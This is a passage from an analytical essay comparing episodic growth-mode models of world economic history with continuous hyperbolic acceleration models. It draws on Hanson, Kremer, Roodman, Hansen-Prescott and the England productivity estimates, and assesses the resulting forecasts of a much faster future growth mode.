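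The counts are hard to interpret. Some remains decay, so older periods look emptier than they were, and Newberry notes that the amount of archaeological material people leave depends on much besides population. Christiano was especially doubtful about using radiocarbon to measure growth across a change in how people lived, because new habits also change what they leave behind. This is a serious problem for the transition to farming, when people settled down and began to store food. It is also unclear whether "intensive" farming has a fixed meaning in this literature or is partly a label for whatever farming was under way when the count of dates began to rise. Garfinkel conceded that point and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for distinguishing a few separate speedups from continuous acceleration.

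Other kinds of evidence support a real increase. Archaeologists have found signs of a sharp rise in birth rates after people adopted farming, which they call the Neolithic demographic transition. Deaths could have risen too, but genetic evidence also indicates faster population growth. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011), whom Newberry quotes, estimated that farming populations grew five times as fast as hunter-gatherers had in earlier expansions. That is far below the 246-fold speedup in Hanson's CES fit. The two figures need not conflict, because Hanson's is a ratio of long-run averages, whereas the genetic estimate is relative to foragers whose populations were expanding.

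Forager populations could grow quickly. Recent hunter-gatherer populations have grown at rates that, if sustained through prehistory, would have made today's world population many orders of magnitude larger than it is. Estrada (2019), in *The Population Paradox*, contrasts these rates with long-run growth of nearly zero over some 150,000 years. If prehistoric foragers were similar to recent ones, crashes or long declines must have cancelled almost all their growth. The hunting mode's tiny growth rate would then be an average over many booms and busts. Farming could have raised that average partly by making the busts rarer or milder, but this evidence cannot separate that effect from faster growth in good times.

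McEvedy and Jones explained the change by arguing that foragers had multiplied mainly by occupying new territory, and that little was left by 10,000 BC. After that, numbers could rise only if people lived more densely, and planting crops allowed this because land feeds more people on plants than on meat. Typical density in Europe rose from less than 0.1 people per square kilometre to about one. Garfinkel added that settled farmers could clear land, improve their crops and herds, and accumulate draft animals, while people who moved from camp to camp could accumulate very little. Christiano accepted that one would expect farming to cause a break once people grew more food than they found.

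Another explanation is that more people have more ideas, so the largest populations should innovate first. Birchenall tested this using genetic diversity as a measure of past population size. Before farming, sub-Saharan Africa had the most diverse population, which suggests it was the largest. Yet by Birchenall's account, farming began there later than in any other region where people invented it independently. This counts against a simple link between population and invention, but it isn't decisive, because a population can also be diverse because it is old, and Africa had few animals suitable for domestication.

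### When growth began in England

England has far better records than the world as a whole, including wages and population estimates that go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used them in *When Did Growth Begin?* to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870, meaning the part of output that the amounts of land, labour and capital do not explain (the A in the production function).

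In its simplest form, their method starts from an economy that produces output with labour L and a fixed amount of land Z, so that Y = A·Z^α·L^(1−α). If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds, then

ln(wage) = constant + ln A − α·ln L

If productivity stays the same, wages fall as population rises, and α determines how steeply. If α were 0.5, halving the population would raise wages by 41%. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues provide something close to an experiment, because they halved England's population between 1300 and 1450 for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the rise in wages that followed. They could then attribute any wage change not explained by population to productivity.

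The result is visible even without the statistics. Wages rose as population fell, then declined as it recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, wages would have been higher in 1630 with the same population. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which cannot happen in this model unless productivity is growing.

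| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | about 2% | about 0.2% |
| 1810–1860 | about 5% | about 0.5% |

These estimates come from a version of the model that also includes capital and allows land to become less important after 1760. Before steam power, most energy came from land, through woods and pasture for draught animals. Coal removed much of this need, so the fixed supply of land limited a growing workforce less. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to land's declining importance rather than to faster productivity growth. When they leave this decline out of the model, they find a much larger break in productivity around 1810.

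Other scholars date the start differently. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) estimate that output per person in Britain rose slowly but steadily from 1270. Gregory Clark's series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose 95% between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose 162% over the same years. Employment data give some support to the later date of 1600, because the share of English workers in agriculture began its long fall at about that time. Bouscasse and colleagues have the most complete evidence, which suggests that England's transition took at least two and a half centuries and passed through an intermediate growth rate. That resembles the slow industrial transition in Hanson's fit, although the comparison is between one country's productivity and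 world output.

The English evidence can also be used to check De Long's method of estimating income from population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that a doubling of real income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points a year. De Long's relation gives 0.34 points for a doubling from $400 to $800, which falls inside that range. But plague reverses the relation, because the population shrinks while the survivors grow richer. Applied to England after 1348, De Long's rule would have indicated falling incomes when wages were rising strongly. Population took more than a century to make up half of the loss from a plague, so wages could stay well above their usual level for generations, which an estimate based on population would miss.

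### New crops, coal and high wages

World population growth had picked up before steam power mattered. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.21% a year between 1500 and 1750, more than three times the average for the previous fifteen centuries. One likely cause is the Columbian exchange, the transfer of plants, animals and diseases between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. Potatoes and maize gave farmers in Europe, Asia and Africa more food from the same land. Garfinkel describes the exchange as something of a fluke, which makes the years after 1500 a poor guide to how growth would otherwise have gone. But the voyages were arguably themselves a product of economic and technical progress.

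The size of the effect is uncertain. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2011) used the McEvedy and Jones figures to estimate how much the potato had contributed to population growth. Guinnane repeated part of the analysis, making more allowance for the weaknesses of those figures, and some of the results did not hold up.

Coal cannot have started the acceleration, because it had little effect on growth before the nineteenth century. In Allen's account, which Garfinkel summarises, expanding trade first brought a boom to England, particularly in textiles, and made English wages unusually high. High wages gave employers a reason to pay for labour-saving machines, and unusually cheap coal made those machines inexpensive to run. Work in trade and manufacturing had also made more people literate and numerate. The same inventions might have lost money in a country with cheap labour and expensive fuel.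 Once they were profitable in England, people kept improving them until they were profitable elsewhere too.

The new productivity estimates fit parts of this account. Growth from about 1600 is consistent with an explanation that begins with trade, and land's declining importance after 1760 is consistent with a later role for coal. But English real wages fell between 1450 and 1600 and stagnated in the eighteenth century. Allen compares England with other countries rather than with its own past, so these wage trends do not refute his argument, but an English series alone cannot confirm it either. Theories that credit the political settlement of 1688 fit the dates less well, since productivity had been growing for most of a century by then. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier developments, such as printing, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the growth of international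 trade.

With so many possible causes, it is unclear why growth changed in one short period. Christiano objected that if seven things hold growth back and each changes at its own time, growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries and that some probably set off others, though he never found historians' accounts of that chain quite satisfying.

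### A model in which the new method waits until it pays

Growth can also change quickly without any sudden change in its causes. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, showed this with an economy that has two ways of making the same good. The old method resembles a family farm and needs land. The new one resembles a factory and does not. With the values that they chose for the 1998 version, the two production functions are

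old: Y = 1.032^t · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · Z^0.3

new: Y = 1.518^t · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where K is capital, L labour, Z a fixed quantity of land, and t the number of 35-year periods, each about a generation. The productivity of the old method rises by 3.2% in each period and that of the new by 51.8%, or about 0.09% and 1.2% a year. Both rates stay the same throughout.

At first everyone uses the old method, and the economy is Malthusian: the population grows by about 0.3% a year and absorbs the gains from better technology. Wages and the return on capital therefore stay constant. Call them w and r. A factory would have to hire workers and capital at these prices, and it could do so without a loss only if

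1.518^t > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is what it would cost to make one unit of output if the factory's productivity were 1. While that cost exceeds the factory's actual productivity, a factory would lose money, so nobody builds one. But the cost stays constant because population growth holds wages down, while productivity, the left-hand side, rises by half every generation, so the new method must eventually become profitable. Someone who saw only output and wages would have no warning, because neither changes before that point.

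Workers and capital then begin to leave the old sector. In the simulation, less than 1% of them remain there after three generations, or about a century. Income per person, previously flat, grows at an increasing rate until it reaches 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. Population growth no longer lowers wages, because the factories need no land. It rises until the population also doubles in a generation, then declines. Hansen and Prescott took this population pattern from historical data on income and population growth and did not try to explain it. Land also becomes less important, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. Some production by the old method always continues, because land has no other use in the model and its rent can fall until farming it is profitable.

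The model gives an economic reason, missing from Hanson's equations, why a faster way of producing would stay out of use and then spread quickly. It also shows that an abrupt change in growth is not evidence of an abrupt event such as a great invention. The date of the switch depends on how productive the new method is, so bad institutions or policies can delay it. Hansen and Prescott suggest that this is one reason England industrialised before China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

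However, much of the result comes from the assumptions. The new method improves by 1.2% a year for centuries before anyone uses it, and the model does not explain who improves it or how. Extending that rate back a thousand years would make a factory about 150,000 times less productive than at the moment of the switch, a figure with no obvious historical meaning. Hansen and Prescott chose the rate to match growth after the Second World War, so the model explains only why a higher rate, once possible, would take over, and does not predict how fast the industrial economy would grow. Hansen and Prescott published the final version in 2002.

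The English estimates fit the model only loosely. In the model, productivity rises by a steady 0.9% a decade until the first factories, but Bouscasse and colleagues find no growth before 1600 and then about 2% a decade for two centuries. The model has only two methods, so it cannot account for a change in England well before the factory system spread.

### The jump after 1800 and the shape of the farming era

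None of these errors could remove the increase in growth after 1800. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.97% a year between 1800 and 2000. If it had grown that fast ever since AD 1, only about two dozen people would have been alive in AD 1. Output growth increased even more than population growth, because income per person has also risen many times over since 1800.

Whether growth was steady within the farming era is a separate question. The table gives average population growth in Kremer's figures, as De Long reproduced them.

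| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000–200 BC | 0.14% | 500 years |
| 200 BC–AD 600 | 0.04% | 1,900 years |
| 600–1200 | 0.10% | 700 years |
| 1200–1400 | −0.01% | – |
| 1400–1750 | 0.21% | 340 years |
| 1750–1850 | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 0.74% | 94 years |
| 1950–2000 | 1.8% | 38 years |

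Hanson's farming mode has a doubling time of 909 years, which is an average over periods in which population doubled in 500 years, in 1,900 years or not at all. Some of this variation must be real, such as the effects of plagues, and some must come from guesswork in the population estimates. Newberry prefers to give only a typical growth rate for each era: roughly zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% for farmers and 1% since 1750. Birchenall found that three constant rates, one for each era, fit the usual population estimates very well. But three constant rates would fit almost as well if growth within the farming era had come in waves or had risen slowly throughout.

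Garfinkel considers several alternatives to continuous acceleration. Growth may have been roughly exponential within each era, as in Hanson's model. Or each era may have begun with a surge that gradually faded until the next breakthrough. The alternative he finds most likely is that growth rose and fell for many reasons, beneath a rough upper limit set by how people produced food and energy.

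## The rival model: one continuous acceleration

The main alternative to a sequence of modes is a single rule for the whole of history: the larger the world economy, the faster it grows. On this view farming and industry are stretches of one curve, and an apparent change of mode is the curve getting steeper, helped or delayed by luck. The rule is

growth rate = s·y^B

with B above zero, where y is output or, in the older work, population. If B is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast.

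### Why the curve reaches infinity

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the quantity z = y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. Differentiating gives dz/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Since dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), the powers of y cancel, leaving dz/dt = −sB. So z falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on a definite date, at which point y is infinite. If t* is that date, the solution is

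y = (sB(t* − t))^(−1/B)

This holds for any B above zero. The growth rate along the curve is 1/(B(t* − t)), so it depends only on B and the time left until t*.

Doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55 for world product, which makes each doubling about a third shorter than the last (2^(−0.55) ≈ 0.68). A 20-year doubling would be followed by doublings of 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years, and the whole infinite series would take 63 years.

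### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for a B above zero starts from the fact that an idea, such as the plough, takes the same effort to invent however many people will use it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with the Malthusian account of population. In his simplest version, output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed at 1. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income returns to subsistence, p must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share of income, 1 − α, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

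Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research output per person. Together the two assumptions give

growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

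The demographer Ronald Lee had published a model with the same loop in 1988, but a different motive for invention. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who held that people take up new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objected that income and the pace of invention have risen together over most of history, whereas Boserup's account implies that people should have tried less hard to invent as they grew richer.

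China and India seem to count against Kremer, since for much of the modern era they had the most people but not the most inventions. He replies that ideas cross borders, so a country's own population is a poor guide to its technology. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. He also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent, but adding people to a country would still reduce its total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. A fairer test compares societies that had no contact with one another. Among these, Kremer found that technology and population grew faster where the initial population was larger. There are few such cases, however, and the late start of farming in sub-Saharan Africa is evidence against his model.

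B equals 1 if each invention raises technology by a constant percentage. If each invention instead adds a constant absolute amount, population growth is proportional to p^α, or roughly p^(2/3), and the curve still reaches infinity. B would fall to zero only if ideas became much harder to find as technology advanced.

A sudden change in living standards is also consistent with a continuous process. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, studied a growth model in which technology and population increase for thousands of years while income per person barely moves, and then income rises dramatically.

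### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the curve to world population three decades before Kremer. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates from about the time of Christ to 1958 and found a B of about 1. They reasoned that exponential growth suits a population whose members do not affect one another, because if two groups each grow at 1% a year, the two combined do too. People compete with and copy one another, so their number ought to influence the growth rate.

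The fitted curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was apparently a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*.

The day has now passed, but the curve did well for longer than one might expect. In 1994, about halfway to doomsday, world population was still above it, as Willms notes. The growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1% in 1968, when a curve with B = 1 that reaches infinity in late 2026 implies only 1/59, or 1.7%. Population therefore built up a lead over the curve that took decades to disappear. In Kremer's figures, population rose by 47% between 1960 and 1980, so on this model its growth rate should have risen from 2.0% to 3.0%. In the 1980s it was 1.8%. By the start of 2020 the curve had reached about 26 billion people, more than three times the actual number.

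The trend broke because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Kremer's fuller model allows for this change. In it, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income rises above subsistence level when invention speeds up. Once income is high enough, further gains lower population growth instead of raising it. The economist Oded Galor argues that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. A larger population could still produce more ideas, and therefore more output, but the extra output no longer led to further population growth.

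### From population to output

Investment can keep a similar loop going through inputs other than people. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) describes, for example, an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so in the next generation each stock gains four units, rising from two to six. Tripling the first three triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36 units, so output grows ninefold in the second generation after growing fourfold in the first.

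Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the rest of the economy does not affect, and these rates keep total growth steady. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output, constant positive growth is essentially impossible, and the economy either decays or explodes. This is a good reason to treat the curve as more than an extrapolation. But Roodman's example relies on output creating more labour, a link that failed in the 1960s. Digital workers would restore this link. Without it, continued acceleration depends on what further investment in technology and capital can achieve.

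### Adding luck to the curve

A smooth curve treats each departure from it as an isolated miss. Real shocks have lasting effects: if growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. Roodman wrote a model that allows for this in 2020 and posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in 2026. Over each instant, output changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

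The first term produces the hyperbolic curve. The second adds a constant rate of growth or decay, δ, which is a very slow decay in the fit to the longest series. In the third, dW is a random step, up or down, independent of everything before it, and σ sets its typical size.

Every run of the equation produces a different history. In one set of 20 runs starting from the actual output of 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others. The median year for reaching infinity in runs from that starting point is 1527.

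As a proportion of output, the random term is σ·Y^(B/2), so its variance per year rises in proportion to the hyperbolic growth rate. Doubling times shrink at the same pace, so in the model luck matters as much over one doubling in the Bronze Age as over one today. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

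He fitted the model to his own series for world product, which starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at $400 each) and omits De Long's allowance for new goods. His preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. The table shows how these results change with the data.

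| Data | B | Each doubling shorter by | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 32% | 2047 |
| Same, with early output lowered by up to 63% | 0.492 | 29% | 2050 |
| Same, with early output raised up to 2.7-fold | 0.616 | 35% | 2043 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.629 | 35% | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, annual values after 1950 | 0.518 | 30% | 2060 |

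The agreement between the rows is less reassuring than it looks. Roodman moved all the early figures in the same direction, but the most damaging errors affect a single date, such as AD 1. Every row also includes the undisputed acceleration after 1700, which would push B above zero by itself.

The estimated date of infinity is less stable than B. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047, because growth was slower than the curve implies. A smooth curve with B = 0.552 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.552 × 28), or 6.5%, in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.6%. Restarting the curve from the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026, with the same B, moves the date to about 2085.

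### Where history departs from the curve

Roodman also tested the model one date at a time. He fitted it to the data up to a given date, simulated many paths to the next date, and calculated the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from 1700, a two-sided p-value of about 0.1, which alone would be weak evidence. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after the model was refitted to include the earlier surprises. Three such results in a row, somewhere in a series of 14, would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past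 and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

If growth had changed mode, we would expect long runs of high and then low results, but a single curve with more persistent shocks could also produce them. Independent shocks around a single curve are not enough to explain these runs.

### What the extra parameters buy

Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for his sum of four exponentials. But the sum has eight parameters, while the hyperbola has only three (s, B and the date of infinity). A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters.

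One common test, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes each parameter by the logarithm of the number of data points. With 54 points, the penalty for Hanson's five extra parameters is 5 × ln 54, or about 20. The smaller error improves the score by 54 × ln((10/1.8)²), or about 185, so the growth modes score much better. However, the test assumes independent errors, and these are far from independent. One bad century can push every later point off a smooth curve, and the compilers' own exponential assumptions shaped some of the ancient figures.

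Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman debated the two models in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel argued that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. If an economy did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2%, a regression on its whole history would still find B above zero, so the informative data come from before the change. Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated B at roughly −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero. Giving longer intervals more weight put B above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, around the arrival of farming.

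Roodman replied that Garfinkel's paper often tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. Garfinkel accepted this, since an economy with B = 0.5 also accelerates to infinity. The upper end of the regression's range therefore matters as well as the fact that the range includes zero, and it is just short of Roodman's 0.55. The figures before 1700 are compatible with both constant growth and substantial acceleration, even before allowing for errors in the data.

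Christiano objected that a model with three exponentials needs values for several growth rates and dates, and that any particular set of values is improbable before one looks at the data. He considered continuously rising growth, with noise, a simpler starting point than growth that jumped twice. He suspected that people take the jumps seriously mainly because they grew up with stories about revolutions. He added that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best data, and that three plain exponentials fit those centuries terribly.

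That last criticism applies to a model with abrupt switches. Hanson's CES version follows average growth since 1700 quite closely, though it needs a separate parameter to make the industrial transition slow enough. Garfinkel argued instead that a change that took a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was under way, so we cannot use the data after 1500 to tell the two accounts apart.

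Garfinkel relied more on economic history. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made little technical progress. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so institutions can hold growth back for decades regardless of scale. Similar barriers might once have affected every country. Christiano thought that a delay of a few centuries in China was well within the random variation of a model like Roodman's, which can shift events by about 500 years. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of the world total, but it leaves the location and timing of the Industrial Revolution to chance, and those are what historians most want to explain.

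Roodman objected mainly that nobody had stated the episodic view precisely enough to test. Any curve fits the data if one calls the remainder "error" and makes no assumptions about how the errors behave. He also knew of no simple differential equation (a rule for how the economy changes given its current state) that produces repeated episodes. Hansen and Prescott's two-method economy comes close, but it switches only once, and they chose both rates of technical progress themselves. Even so, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because of his own result for 1820, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

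### Forecasts that differ and forecasts that do not

Both models, extended forward, imply that growth will become much faster than it is today, so the disagreement about the past makes little difference to that forecast. Garfinkel, who leans towards separate transitions, reasoned that after two jumps in the growth rate, a simple extrapolation gives more than a 50% chance of at least one more. Christiano, who leans towards continuous acceleration, said that history alone supports only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether a takeoff will happen soon.

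Repeated growth modes would also take the size of the economy to infinity. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the last, all future modes together take a finite time. When Roodman added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, with sharp growth and sharp decline both possible.

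The models differ over what several decades of steady growth mean. On a continuous curve, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by 46%, so steady growth is evidence against the curve, or at least a reason to postpone its dates. In a sequence of modes, steady growth is normal between transitions and has little bearing on whether another will come. (Hanson's CES fit is an exception, since it puts the economy in the middle of a transition and implies that growth should still be rising.)

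The two models also differ in how fast growth would change. In Hanson's hypothetical transition, annual growth rises from 6% to 500% in five years, while output doubles fewer than five times. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55, the same rise in the growth rate takes 30 years and nearly nine doublings of output.

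## Projecting the size and date of the next mode

Hanson turned his model into a forecast by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. His preferred fit gives an economy that doubles about every two weeks, with possible arrival dates from 1976 to 2120. The result depends heavily on which past changes one treats as transitions and how one counts the growth between them.

For each past mode, Hanson calculates how many times faster it grew than the mode before and how much world product grew while it lasted. He expresses both in doublings, so a speedup of seven doublings means growth 2^7, or 128, times as fast. He assumes that both numbers for each new mode are random draws from fixed distributions, so the past values are a sample from those distributions and each is a possible value for the next mode.

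### How fast the next mode would be

The industrial doubling time in the CES fit is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing it by each past speedup gives three possible doubling times for the next mode.

| Past speedup | Factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Farming to industry | 2^7.2 ≈ 147 | 2.3 weeks |
| Animal brains to hunting | 2^7.3 ≈ 158 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 2^7.9 ≈ 239 | 1.3 weeks |

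The last column shows Hanson's own results, which presumably come from unrounded factors. The rounded factors give 2.2, 2.1 and 1.4 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.1 weeks would be about 30 million times as large after a year.

The sum of four exponentials gives answers that vary much more. Its industrial doubling time is 15 years and its past speedups are 1.9, 3.9, 7.2 and 8.1 doublings, so the next doubling time could be 4 years, 1 year, 0.1 years or 0.05 years (about 20 days). The two longest times come from the unnamed 58-year term. Treating the change from 860 years to 15 as a single transition gives a 57-fold speedup and a next doubling time of about three months.

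When Hanson first announced the idea in June 1998, he gave a range of one month to four years. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks appeared only with the CES fit. He called this range "remarkably precise" and the forecast "fantastic and radical". In a later abstract, he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" such a mode.

### When it would arrive

Hanson estimates the date of the next mode by asking when the industrial mode will have lasted for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, and the answer depends on what one counts.

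| Fit, and what one counts | As many doublings as farming | As many as hunting | As many as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, doublings of world product | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode's own term | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum, doublings of world product | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |

The sum has one more sample date, 1963, from the 58-year term.

In the first row, world product had doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, compared with 7.6 times under farming and 8.9 under hunting. Two of the three dates had therefore passed before Hanson published them. The second row starts the count in 2020, when the industrial term becomes the larger part of the CES formula. Farming's term doubled about 7.6 times while it was the larger part, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each take 48 years, which gives a date of 2067. With the same data and fitted curve, changing the counting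 rule moves the farming-based date by 91 years.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) uses a different kind of model, which gives an even later date. It explains growth by the supply of investment and the demand for it. People's impatience limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in the fast mode. From historical trends, Hanson estimated that the change to the fast mode was about a century and a half away, around 2150. He wrote this in the same month as the mailing-list announcement, which had suggested a transition within about 50 years.

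### The 2008 version

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave general readers a simpler version, in which a speedup of 60 to 250 times would soon have the economy doubling "in somewhere from a week to a month". He started from a doubling time of 15 years, which that speedup would cut to between three weeks and three months, not a week to a month. The same speedup applied to the 6.3-year doubling time of the CES fit gives a little over one week to five and a half weeks. Hanson therefore probably combined the doubling time of one fit with the forecast of the other.

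He counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, and concluded that a transition seemed "already overdue". If the industrial era lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the transition would come by around 2075. That date also relies on the CES fit, in which growth keeps speeding up. At a constant 15 years per doubling, the remaining six doublings would have taken until 2098, and at today's slower rate the sixteenth would be complete around 2140.

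### A sample of two or three

If Hanson is right that the speedups come from one fixed distribution, the next speedup is as likely as each of the three past ones to be the largest of the four, or the smallest. It therefore has a one-in-four chance of exceeding all three past speedups and a one-in-four chance of falling below them all. That leaves only a 50% chance that it falls within the past range, which would give a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

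If we make the stronger assumption that the speedups, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution, the three past values give a 95% prediction interval of 5.6 to 9.3 doublings. The next doubling time would then be between three and a half days and seven weeks. Almost all of this apparent precision comes from the brain-growth value. Without it, only two speedups remain, and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 15 doublings. The next doubling time could then be anything from about an hour and a half to seven years, which is slower than the industrial mode in the same fit.

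That value is the least secure, because Hanson could have measured something other than brain size. He combined two estimates, that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and that brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Animal mass alone would have doubled only about eight times instead of 16, which would move the projected date from 2072 to around 1980. The speedup is less sensitive to this choice, since using animal mass would shorten the next doubling time only from about two weeks to about one.

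The speedups are also not independent measurements. Two of them are calculated from the doubling time for hunters, so an error in that figure raises one and lowers the other. If hunters had doubled every 112,000 years instead of 224,000, the step from brains to hunting would be about 300-fold and the step from hunting to farming about 120-fold. These two speedups look alike partly because of where a few very uncertain prehistoric estimates happen to put the hunting rate.

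### Choosing the modes afterwards

Hanson decided how many modes there were after looking at the whole curve. This tends to leave only large speedups in the sample, because a small acceleration is hard to distinguish from noise within a longer mode. The list of modes can also change easily when the data are revised. The March 2000 draft included a prehistoric speedup of only about four times, which disappeared when Hanson replaced the oldest population estimates.

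One could also extend the list backwards. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggested a still earlier era in which the universe itself grew. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong post, names the origin of life and the emergence of general intelligence as other candidates, but leaves them out because too little is known about them. The post also warns that transitions in a series may not concern the same quantity. When aluminium vapour cools, it condenses and then freezes, and both changes affect its density. Near absolute zero it becomes a superconductor, which changes how it conducts electricity. The list of growth modes has the same problem where it moves from brain size to population.

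No theory predicts that the speedups will be similar, either. Hanson's proposal that each mode becomes possible at a certain economic scale would explain why transitions happen, but it doesn't imply that the required scales are evenly spaced or that each new mode is faster by a similar factor. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no strong reason to expect the series to follow a particular pattern, though he finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

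The claim that a transition is overdue also assumes that modes tend to end after a typical number of doublings. If a transition is instead equally likely in every doubling, a long wait does not make the next one more likely. Hanson's figures contain two transitions in about 27 doublings of world product, including growth since 2000. At that rate, and with output doubling every 22 years, the chance of another transition by 2100 is about 22%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 59%, because the figures contain only two transitions. This estimate summarizes the evidence on timing better than any of the sample dates, and is reason to take a transition seriously but not to expect it in a particular decade.

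### Whether earlier forecasts would have looked as strange

Hanson expected readers to find a two-week doubling time too fantastic to consider, but argued that similar predictions before previous transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. The economist Arnold Kling, who doubted that brain emulation was possible, made the same point to a reader at Econlib (2008). He said that doubling every month would be ridiculously fast today, but that the growth of the past 50 years was also ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500. Another reader objected that earlier jumps had started from almost nothing, so the next could not be as large in percentage terms. That argument would also have ruled out the Industrial Revolution, which began from a far larger economy than farming did and still raised the growth rate many times over.

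The reply shows that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject the forecast, but not that the method works. One way to test the method is to apply it to the last transition. A forecaster in the farming era who somehow knew Hanson's parameters would have had two past speedups, of about 150 and 250 times. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by these factors, the forecaster would have predicted that the economy would double every four to six years in the next mode. This is close to the 6.3 years of the CES fit, but the world economy has never grown that fast for long. The forecaster would have got the date badly wrong, expecting industry to take over around AD 3200 if farming lasted for as many doublings as hunting, or around AD 9700 if it lasted for as many as brain growth.

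### Repeating the step

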